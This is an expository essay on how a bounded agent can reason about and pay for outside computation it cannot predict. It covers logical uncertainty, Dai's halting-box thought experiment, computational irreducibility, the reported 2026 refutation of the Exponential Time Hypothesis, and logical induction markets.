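# How a Bounded Agent Can Use Outside Computation Whose Result It Cannot Predict

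## The problem: a question the agent can ask but not answer

A bounded agent is a decision-maker that can perform only a limited number of computing steps before it must act, such as a person or a computer program with a deadline. Many bounded agents can use an outside computer, a more powerful machine that runs programs the agent sends and returns the results. For example, an engineer might run a simulation on a cluster overnight, or a chess player might analyze a position with an engine. The agent knows exactly what it has asked but cannot work out the answer beforehand. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Its standard form handles this situation badly because it describes an agent that has already finished every calculation it could need.

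### A bet on a program

Suppose an agent can perform 10⁹ steps per decision and has two options. Option A pays 0.6 for certain. Option B pays 1 if a particular program outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent has the program's source code and knows that the program stops after 10¹⁵ steps and outputs 0 or 1. Before choosing, the agent can pay an outside computer 0.05 to run the program. In the next round, a new program of the same kind arrives, with the same options and fee. The agent sees only the payoff of the option it took.

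The agent would use up the step budgets of a million decisions if it ran the program itself. If it buys the run and the report is 1, it takes B and nets 0.95. If the report is 0, it takes A and nets 0.55, less than if it had taken A without asking.

One way to judge the agent over many rounds is by its regret, the reward it misses compared with a stated benchmark policy. Suppose half the programs output 1. A policy that knew every output without having to compute it would earn 1 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the others, an average of 0.8. An agent that always takes A earns 0.6, so its regret against that benchmark is 0.2 per round. Its regret is zero against the better of the two fixed policies, always A or always B. A regret figure therefore means little without its benchmark, and a benchmark that no bounded agent could follow may be the wrong standard.

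The agent's uncertainty about option B is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The source code determines the output, and a larger machine could compute it from the same code without any further information. Under empirical uncertainty, by contrast, an agent lacks facts about the world, such as how a die landed. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, describes an extreme case in which an agent could be certain of the one correct mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what that description implies.

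The outside computer also adds some empirical uncertainty, since it is a physical device that can fail or a service whose owner can cheat. An agent that reads a 1 on the screen has learned a fact about the machine, and it must still infer a fact about the program.

### Why the standard theory only recommends computing the answer

Under Bayesian decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the option with the highest expected payoff. The usual statement of the theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows, so it gives every logical truth probability 1. Whether the program outputs 1 is a mathematical question, so the agent must assign probability 1 to that output if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and can never assign 0.5.

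The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. A person who complied fully with the theory would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year that the problem was "entirely general", because it concerns all logical consequences, not just the digits of π.

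The running example is modelled on one in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). An agent chooses between an option that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π and one that pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian theory offers only the advice to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which no realistic reasoner can do. Yet if nobody with limited computing power can guess such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems plainly right, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why. As far as they know, it is an open question whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

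The theory gives the agent no reason to pay 0.05 for the outside computer, even though its advice is to compute the answer. It assumes that a rational agent is logically omniscient. Such an agent already has the output and would pay nothing for it, so the theory implies that every computer in the world is worthless to a rational agent. How much an agent should be willing to pay depends on its ignorance of the output, which the theory rules out.

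Logical omniscience also fails as an ideal for real agents to approximate. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which a safe option pays 1/2, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent knows that it will pick the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it should switch. If it knows that it will pick the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. No deterministic agent can both know its choice and choose best, however fast its computer is.

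According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory could prescribe the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the right odds on an unproved conjecture. Their more modest goal is an agent that learns, over a long sequence of decisions, to do well in the limit. Such an agent may start with foolish odds on the digits of π, as long as it eventually bets evenly. The running example has a new program in each round because the agent could not learn from a single bet.

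### The hypothesis that does not fit

A learning agent compares hypotheses, and its hypothesis class is the set of models or recommendations it can consider. Oesterheld and colleagues mention classes such as all computable hypotheses, all three-layer neural networks and all programs of eight megabytes. The agent in the example can use a hypothesis only if it can get a prediction from that hypothesis within 10⁹ steps.

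That requirement excludes the correct hypothesis about option B, which is that it pays whatever the program outputs. The agent can write this hypothesis in one line, but computing its prediction takes 10¹⁵ steps unless the program has a shortcut. (A process without one is computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can find its later states substantially faster than by running it.) Because the agent cannot find out what the hypothesis predicts, it cannot give the hypothesis credit when the prediction comes true. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about Bayesian learning in general, which requires every hypothesis to assign each observation a probability in advance.

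Many guarantees in learning theory rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the agent's class. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant warn, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can fail to match actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that nine programs in ten output 1 and that one in ten does, while the real outputs look like fair coin flips. Suppose also that it sees every output, whichever option it takes. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, three more 1s than 0s put the odds at 729 to 1. In a run of coin flips, the lead switches between 1s and 0s again and again, so the agent swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and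 near-certainty in the other. Whenever the 1s are ahead, it takes option B and earns 0.5 on average, when it would have earned 0.6 from A.

Adding the hypothesis that half the outputs are 1 would fix this agent's problem, and evaluating it takes little computation. The same is true of the hypothesis that option B pays whatever the outside computer reported. The agent needs a single step to turn a report into a prediction, and it can compare the prediction with the payoff each time it takes B. It still can't evaluate the exact model of the program within its budget, but it can easily evaluate a rule for using the computer's answers. An older argument about a much stranger machine depends on whether such a rule can replace the missing hypothesis.

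### The halting box

Wei Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a message to a mailing list on the philosophy of possible worlds, tells a story about aliens who sell black boxes. The aliens claim that each box solves the halting problem by taking a program once an hour and reporting whether that program would ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for all programs. Earth's scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no error. People want to buy the boxes, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it.

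This guardian reasons from the universal prior, which covers every computable world and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A world that contains a real halting box is not computable, so its prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor for each piece of evidence, so no evidence can raise it above zero. The guardian must therefore attribute the box's correct answers to luck, however many there are.

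A broader prior allows for more boxes but still rules some out. Dai noted that a prior built on machines that can solve the halting problem gives probability zero to boxes that solve the halting problem for those machines, and the same problem recurs at each higher level. Dai had earlier proposed a prior over everything describable in set theory, and found that it failed in the same way for a device that could decide every set-theoretic statement.

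Ben Goertzel (2005), an AI researcher, replied that the story has a simpler moral. He argued that "uncomputable" and "uncomputable with the resources I have" are equivalent to a finite mind, because it could not grasp any evidence that would distinguish them. If he is right, a program of 10¹⁵ steps is to the agent in the example roughly what the halting problem is to an ordinary computer. The analogy is limited because the guardian cannot believe that the box exists, while the bounded agent can easily believe in a machine a million times faster than itself. But the agent still cannot work out from this belief what the machine will report.

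The cryptographer Hal Finney (2005) doubted that tests could ever show that the box is genuine. A correct answer to a problem that humans have already solved might show only that the box has more computing power than they do. A correct answer to an unsolved problem is evidence only if humans can verify it, and a box with a fast method for all efficiently checkable problems would pass that test too. (Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.) Dai suggested testing the box with hard problems that the tester makes by picking a random solution and then constructing a problem around it, so that the tester knows the answer without having to search for it.

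No test of this kind can prove that the box is a halting oracle. A participant in *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observed that for any finite set of programs, some ordinary program gives the right halting answers. The box might hold only a table that is correct for every program up to some enormous size. A buyer can run only finitely many tests, so a large enough table would pass every test that a true oracle would pass. Finney had already concluded that a box that solves every problem one gives it is "probably worth the money", whether or not it is an oracle.

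Another reply in the LessWrong discussion defends the guardian's prior, which one can read as a weighted vote among all computable prediction methods rather than a claim about what the world is made of. If a method starts with weight w, the combined forecast can do worse than that method by at most log₂(1/w) bits in total over the whole future, in any environment. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 100 bits. If a human buyer is computable, the buyer's own prediction method is included in the vote. So even if the guardian cannot believe in the box, in the long run it will predict the box's answers about as well as people who do.

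A participant in the same discussion answered with Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program made of random coin flips halts. No program can generate its digits. Suppose the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand binary digits, and humans verify a few over some generations. Each success would make a person more confident in the rest of the sheet, but the participant argued that a predictor using the universal prior would stay at 50 per cent for every new digit, because no program can predict the digits better than chance.

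That last step holds only for a predictor that has not observed the sheet. Once the thousand digits are among its observations, "the next verified digit will match the sheet" is a short computable rule, and each match doubles the rule's odds relative to a coin flip. If the odds started at a million to one against the rule, about twenty matches would make them even. The agent in the running example can learn to use the reports it buys in the same way. The objection still applies to digits that nobody will ever verify. The person has an opinion about what those digits are, but the predictor arguably has none, because it forecasts only its own observations. Similarly, when the report in the example is 0 and the agent takes A, it never sees what B would have paid, so a machine that wrongly reported 0 could go undetected for as long as the agent followed its reports.

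Good prediction does not guarantee good decisions either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised agent built on the universal prior, all assume realizability. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) describes a game meant to show how such an agent can decide badly. It uses the busy beaver numbers BB(n), which grow faster than any computable function. The player bets on successive symbols of a string made of BB(1) ones, then BB(2), then BB(4) and so on, with a zero after each run. A bet on 0 pays 1 if correct, while a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A person who knows the rule sees that zeros soon become so rare that one should always bet on 1. An agent with the universal prior keeps giving a zero slightly too much probability at places with short descriptions, such as twice the length of the last run. It bets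 on 0 there and loses the small sure payment, and over an endless game its losses grow without limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the prior in the exchange, had asked whether such failures arise only in a hostile environment. This game has no adversary, but it is very contrived, and the person starts out knowing the rule. In a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai left open whether an agent built on the prior would be good enough in practice despite its wrong beliefs.

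In the 2009 exchange, Dai made a remark that is more useful for the bounded case than any of the games. A Bayesian agent is not supposed to change its prior, but it can build or acquire an external calculating device. Dai suggested that perhaps we should then treat the agent and the device as a single extended agent, with beliefs that the agent alone could not have had. Dai did not develop this idea, and developing it for the agent with 10⁹ steps requires settling several questions that are easy to confuse with one another.

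### What the agent has to settle

Before any report arrives, the agent has to estimate the probability that this program outputs 1, using less computation than running it would take. If that probability is above 0.6, option B is better than option A even without the machine. Whether to spend 0.05 on a run also depends on how likely the report is to change the agent's choice and how much the agent would gain from the change. The value of computation is this expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the run.

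After paying for the machine's report, the agent can still choose not to follow it. How far to rely on it depends on the machine's record. Oesterheld and colleagues offer a standard for learning from such records in their boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which keeps testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards than it expects and follows those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. Even a good record doesn't prove that the machine is right about today's program, and the agent has only 10⁹ steps to check an answer that took 10¹⁵ steps to produce.

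## When a computation has no shortcut

The agent would not need the outside computer if a shortcut let it find the output of a 10¹⁵-step program within its own 10⁹ steps. Some long computations have such a shortcut. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁵ one by one takes about 10¹⁵ additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. It is very hard to prove that a program is irreducible, meaning that it has no such shortcut, even when this is easy to suspect.

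### Wolfram's idea and its gaps

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s while studying cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. If the row starts with one black cell, the pattern can spread one cell to each side per step, so simulating n steps takes about n² cell updates.

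Some cellular automata can be predicted without simulating every step. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the black cells fall where Pascal's triangle has odd numbers, and entry k of row n is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n. Finding the colour of a cell in row 10¹⁵ therefore takes a comparison of two binary numbers of at most 50 digits, rather than about 10³⁰ cell updates. Rules 30 and 110 produce intricate patterns that seem to have no such shortcut. Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour also lack one, so the only way to learn their state after n steps is to go through the steps.

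Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this is too strict if taken literally. A program could simulate Rule 30 with all the colours reversed and switch them back at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's own states, but nobody would call it a shortcut.

Requiring only that no program be faster than the simulation does not work either, at least for a single question, because the fastest program for one fixed question always just prints the answer. Speed also depends on the machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about l² steps to check whether a string of length l is a palindrome, while one with two tapes needs about l. So a sensible definition has to concern one program that answers for every n, on a stated type of machine. It also has to ignore constant factors, because packing more symbols into each tape cell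 can speed up a Turing machine by a constant factor.

In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) argue that Wolfram's principle is useful because it applies to a machine with one fixed input, where the usual measures of complexity do not. They suggest reading it as the claim that nobody knows a shortcut, whether or not one exists. That reading fits the bet in the running example, where either "print 0" or "print 1" gives the right output immediately, but the agent can't tell which.

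Their experiment shows how hard it is to confirm a shortcut even when one seems obvious. They ran nearly three million tiny Turing machines on 21 inputs each, for up to 1,000 steps per input, and used a program that recognises number sequences to fill in the outputs of unfinished runs. For instance, given 3, 6, 9, 12 and a gap, it would fill in 15. To check a filled-in value, they had to run the machine longer, in some cases beyond 20,000 steps.

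### A formal definition

Like Wolfram's, Zwirn and Delahaye's definition emphasizes the steps that lead to a result, but it allows for extra steps along the way. Let f(n) be the n-th state of a process or, more generally, any function that a program can compute from n.

An enumerating machine is a program that, given n, writes f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Simulating the process means running such a machine. Let T(n) be the running time of the best enumerating machine, meaning one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor.

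A program approximates an enumerating machine if, on the way to its answer, it writes data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ from which one fixed helper program can quickly recover f(1), f(2), …, f(n). The original definition required the helper's time to be a vanishing fraction of T(n)/n, the simulation's average time per step. This was too strict for the definition's own examples. For Rule 30, T(n)/n is about n, and a helper needs about n steps just to write out row n. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, therefore allowed the helper a constant multiple of T*(n)/n, where T*(n) is the time of the fastest program of any kind. Under this revised definition, the colour-reversing program qualifies as an approximation.

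The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it for all n uses such an approximation. Zwirn calls f strongly irreducible if this holds at every n, and irreducible if it holds at infinitely many n. The weaker definition covers a function that is hard to compute at odd n and always 1 at even n.

The strong version implies that no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program M that computes f passes, by definition, through r₁, …, rₙ. If we insert the helper after each of these, it writes out f(1), …, f(n) along the way. The result is an enumerating machine, so it takes at least about T(n) steps. The n calls to the helper take at most a constant multiple of T*(n) in total, which is at most a constant multiple of M's own time. So M itself must take at least a fixed fraction of T(n).

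The proof is short because the definition already assumes most of what one would want to know, that every program must follow the path. The theorem adds only that following the path takes time. The constant factor also matters more to a bounded agent than to a theorist. A program that needed a millionth of the simulation's steps at every n would be compatible with irreducibility, but it would bring a 10¹⁵-step run within the agent's budget.

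Nobody has shown that any particular process meets the definition. Zwirn writes in *Explaining Emergence* (2023) that even the existence of irreducible functions is an open mathematical problem. Zwirn and Delahaye had listed some candidates, among them Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 and the n-th prime number, but the last two have shortcuts. Repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰²⁴ in ten multiplications and skips nearly all the smaller powers. For primes, Jeffrey Lagarias, Victor Miller and Andrew Odlyzko published a method in 1985 that counts the primes below x in roughly x^(2/3) steps without listing them, and a few such counts are enough to find the n-th prime. Finding the 10¹⁵-th prime this way takes something like 10¹¹ steps, whereas listing the primes would mean writing out 10¹⁵ of them. Rules 30 and 110 remain plausible candidates, but the case for them is that people have looked for shortcuts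 and not found any.

### Undecidable, slow, sequential

People often support claims of irreducibility with theorems about other kinds of difficulty, and the theorems do not transfer.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The halting problem is the standard example. Another comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton: no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. But anyone can compute what the pattern looks like after n steps, by running it. These undecidable questions have no time limit, while irreducibility concerns questions that a long enough run always answers. The agent in the running example faces no undecidable question, since it knows that the program stops after 10¹⁵ steps. (Arguments that go from undecidability to the safety of AI systems need the same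 care.)

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that some problems are unavoidably slow to solve. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, if f(n) is a time limit greater than n and g(n) is a factor that grows faster than log n, then some yes-or-no problems can be solved in f(n)·g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps.

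The proof's idea also applies to the bet. Suppose the agent had a method M that took at most 10⁹ steps and correctly predicted every program of the kind it faces. Someone could then write a program D that runs M on D's own source code, outputs the opposite of M's prediction, and idles until step 10¹⁵. (Programs can obtain their own source code by a standard construction.) D has enough time because even an inefficient simulation of M takes far fewer than a million times as many steps as M, so M is wrong about D. In the general theorem, a program with slightly more time than its predictors runs each of them and outputs the opposite of that predictor's output, and the factor g(n) allows for the overhead of simulating them.

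This proof needs no unproved assumption, and it rules out a universal accelerator. Zwirn and Delahaye derive from it that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine, one that runs any program it receives, by more than about a factor of log² n. But the proof guarantees only that each method fails in at least one case, so M could be wrong about D and right about every program that an agent will ever meet. The theorem also gives no information about Rule 30, because the problems in its proof are constructed only to make their predictors fail.

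Some computations are hard to parallelise, so extra processors help little. Theorists formalise this with P-completeness. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of n, the input's length. Many of these problems can be solved much faster on parallel machines. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a method that is itself easy to parallelise. If a machine with a reasonable number of processors could solve one P-complete problem in time bounded by a power of log n, such machines could do the same for every problem in P. Most theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

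Rule 110 shows how hard such a claim is to prove. Matthew Cook proved that the rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. But his construction made the automaton exponentially slower than the machine it imitated, which left open the possibility that a parallel computer could predict later rows much faster than the automaton produces them. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an efficient construction, which implies that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Even so, Rule 110 may not be irreducible, because their result doesn't rule out a single processor finding row n in n^1.5 steps instead of n². P-completeness does affect what an agent should expect from an outside computer. A machine with a million ordinary processors is not a million times faster at a job in which each step needs the result of the one before.

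### The digits of π

In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula for π that he published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) · [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

It gives the base-16 digits of π, each worth four binary digits, starting from any chosen position. The program skips the first n digits by multiplying the sum by 16ⁿ and keeping only the fractional part. For each of the first n terms, this requires only a remainder, such as that of 16ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by 8k+1, which repeated squaring finds in about log n multiplications of small numbers. The later terms shrink so fast that only a handful are needed. The program never computes the digits it skips and needs very little memory.

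A formula found in 1995 gives the n-th digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. The digits now look reducible under Zwirn's definition, since nothing a program using the formula writes down offers an evident way to recover the earlier digits. The agent gains almost nothing from this, because the program must still add about n terms, and the best methods for computing all n digits take about as long, apart from logarithmic factors. In 2010 Tsz-Wo Sze used a formula of the same type to find the two-quadrillionth binary digit, which took a thousand computers 23 days. The 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit, the one in Oesterheld and colleagues' betting problem, would require about 2.5 × 10⁹⁹ terms.

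Skipping the intermediate results therefore doesn't necessarily save time, which is all that matters to a decision-maker with a deadline. Yet the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 bits to write down, and no theorem rules out a method that computes the digit from those bits in a few thousand steps.

### The shortcut of October 2026

For most claims of this kind, researchers have to rely on an assumption. The most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", with at most three variables in each. The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, and decades of work have reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ.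 *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors polynomial in the length of the formula. If ETH is true, better algorithms could still bring the base below 1.307, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released refutations that their AI systems had found. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether there is one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

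2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so for large enough n it is smaller than cn for any positive constant c. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's proof included a version that a computer had checked line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, describes an algorithm whose core Anthropic's model found without human input.

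Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, although the expert consensus behind it was never complete. Paturi said his first reaction was surprise, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. Earlier the same month, an OpenAI model had also found asymptotically faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and few people had thought the whole-number result was possible.

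None of this makes a real 3-SAT instance easier to solve. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats those of the best older methods. The algorithm rewrites the count as a sum over a network, splits the conditions that tie the network together into pieces that each take little computation to sum, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each repetition lowers the exponent by a constant factor, but the network must be enormous before this saves more computation than it adds. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version has the better proved running time only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, even the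 improved figure is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The paper also proves that no algorithm of the same broad design can beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The refutation does settle some other questions. It also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than ETH. It yields subexponential algorithms for every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT with a small enough increase in size, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among them. Another example is Cluster Editing, which asks whether one can turn a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k links. Researchers had used ETH to show that the running time must grow at least exponentially in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running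 time grows more slowly than that.

For some other problems, the ETH-based argument against a fast algorithm no longer holds, but nobody has found a fast algorithm either. These include many network problems that require the chosen nodes to form one connected piece. The natural formula for connection uses about n log n variables, and at that size the new algorithms no longer give a subexponential time.

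Brunner and colleagues recommend using an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms are not nearly that fast, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. Most of the old lower bounds survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Whether P equals NP remains open. The time hierarchy theorem, the undecidability of the halting problem and the P-completeness of Rule 110 are unaffected, because their proofs do not depend on ETH. However, the conclusion people draw from the P-completeness of Rule 110, that parallel machines cannot skip ahead, still needs its own unproved assumption.

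A bounded agent that believes a program has no shortcut is usually in the same position as those who believed ETH. Its record of failed searches is real evidence, but the agent should still assign some probability to a shortcut existing. The crossover figures matter just as much, because a shortcut that saves time only beyond 2⁴²⁰ clauses is useless to an agent that has 10⁹ steps and must decide today.

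### What stays predictable

Even if a process is irreducible, many facts about it may be easy to find, often including how much computation a run needs. An elementary automaton that starts from one black cell needs about n² updates to reach row n, however intricate the pattern becomes, so the agent can estimate the work before requesting the run. No method can do this for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

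An invariant is a quantity that no step of a process changes, so it stays the same after any number of steps. If a program shuffles a deck of cards by a complicated rule for 10¹⁵ steps, the agent may not know which card ends up on top, but it knows that the deck still contains 52 different cards. Limits on how fast influence can travel also hold for any number of steps, so no cell more than n cells from the starting cell can be black in row n.

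Coarse descriptions can also be predictable, as Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They grouped an automaton's cells into blocks of equal size and gave each block a single new colour based on its contents. They then looked for a simpler automaton that would evolve the blocks correctly, with each of its steps covering several of the original's. Grouping the cells and then running the simpler automaton always had to give the same row as running the original and then grouping.

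Rule 146, which produces disorderly patterns, passes this test with blocks of three cells. A block counts as black if all three of its cells are black, and white otherwise. Under Rule 146 a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cell on either side were all black one step earlier. After three steps, a block is therefore black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks thus follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from the edges and disappear at a predictable time.

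Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 110 is among the 240, so even an automaton that can carry out any computation may have a simple large-scale description. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or for the variants made by mirroring these rules or swapping their colours. The coarse versions lose detail. For example, the coarse version of Rule 146 treats all blocks containing a white cell as the same, and most of the pattern's disorder occurs inside those blocks.

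Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can be sure such a prediction will hold for all starting rows and any number of steps without running them all. This does not apply to Rule 146, where nine cells determine what happens to a block over three steps. Checking all 512 cases proves the match for every starting row and for all time. The objection has more force against regularities that people have only observed, such as the behaviour of Langton's ant, an automaton in which a marker moves around a grid and recolours it. The marker wanders without apparent order for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight track in a repeating cycle of 104 steps. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that people had observed this but nobody could prove it.

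Averages are usually known from observation. About half of the first billion cells in the column below Rule 30's starting cell are black, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that the proportion tends to exactly one half. A frequency may be all that a bounded agent can learn about programs with pseudorandom outputs, which are designed to look like coin flips to anyone with limited computing power. In the running example, the frequency is enough for the agent to choose between the two options without the machine, as long as the agent has no reason to think that today's program is unlike the rest.

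## Forming beliefs about an output before it is computed

An agent that relies on the frequency gives today's program a probability of 0.5 of outputting 1, which a logically omniscient agent could not do. Yet the laws of probability require logical omniscience. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and in standard logic every statement implies a true one. So if the program does output 1, the agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a digit of π and traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

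### The cost of coherence

Probabilities are coherent if they obey all of these laws together. An agent may need a great deal of computation to check whether its probabilities are coherent. Suppose the variables of a 3-SAT formula stand for facts the agent is unsure of. The agent can coherently give the formula a probability above zero only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so it has to solve the 3-SAT problem before it knows which probabilities are coherent. For statements about programs and whole numbers in general, no program can do this check in every case, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

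The standard defence of the laws of probability is that if an agent's betting odds break them, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which it loses money whatever happens. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that to win, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Anyone who has already run the program in the example can take the winning side of each of the agent's even-money bets. The agent loses because its opponent has done more computation, which is a poor reason to call the agent's beliefs irrational. A fairer test would limit the bookmaker's computing power too.

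Good later used the term dynamic probability for a probability that changes through calculation alone, without new evidence. One of his examples was chess, where the position on the board determines the result of perfect play, yet a player's estimate of the chance of winning changes as the analysis goes deeper. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives a simpler case. Two friends see a car with the number 7614829, and one offers the other ten-to-one odds that the number is not prime. About 6 per cent of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the estimate to 12 per cent. It is not divisible by 3, which raises the estimate to 18 per cent, or by 5, which raises it to about 22 per cent. At ten to one, a bet on a prime is worth taking if the probability is above 9 per cent, so the second friend should accept. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet was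 good but lost.)

Good's term describes how such probabilities behave, but not which ones an agent should hold. Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent needs to respect an implication only after proving it. This leaves open what the agent should believe about connections it suspects but has not proved. An agent that must bet on the output of a program of 10¹⁵ steps has little to rely on except such connections.

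### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues use an imaginary market to define good beliefs about mathematics. Each claim, such as "program 7 outputs 1", has a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's probability for the claim is the price of the share. The agent publishes new prices every day and must buy and sell at them.

A deductive process is a program that settles claims over time by adding to a list of proved statements. For example, on day n it might list every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. The record of a program's run is a proof of its output, but a slow program's record is long, so claims about its output may stay unsettled for a long time.

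The traders are also programs. On day n, a trader decides how many shares of each claim to buy or sell at the current prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

While some claims are still open, nobody knows exactly what a trader's shares are worth. The definition therefore considers every possible world, meaning every way of marking all claims true or false that the statements proved so far do not rule out by elementary logic. If Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, with the cash spent or received, and W(…) for their value in world W, the trader's possible net worths are

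W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still possible on day n.

A trader exploits the market if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning it can win without limit while risking only a bounded amount. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

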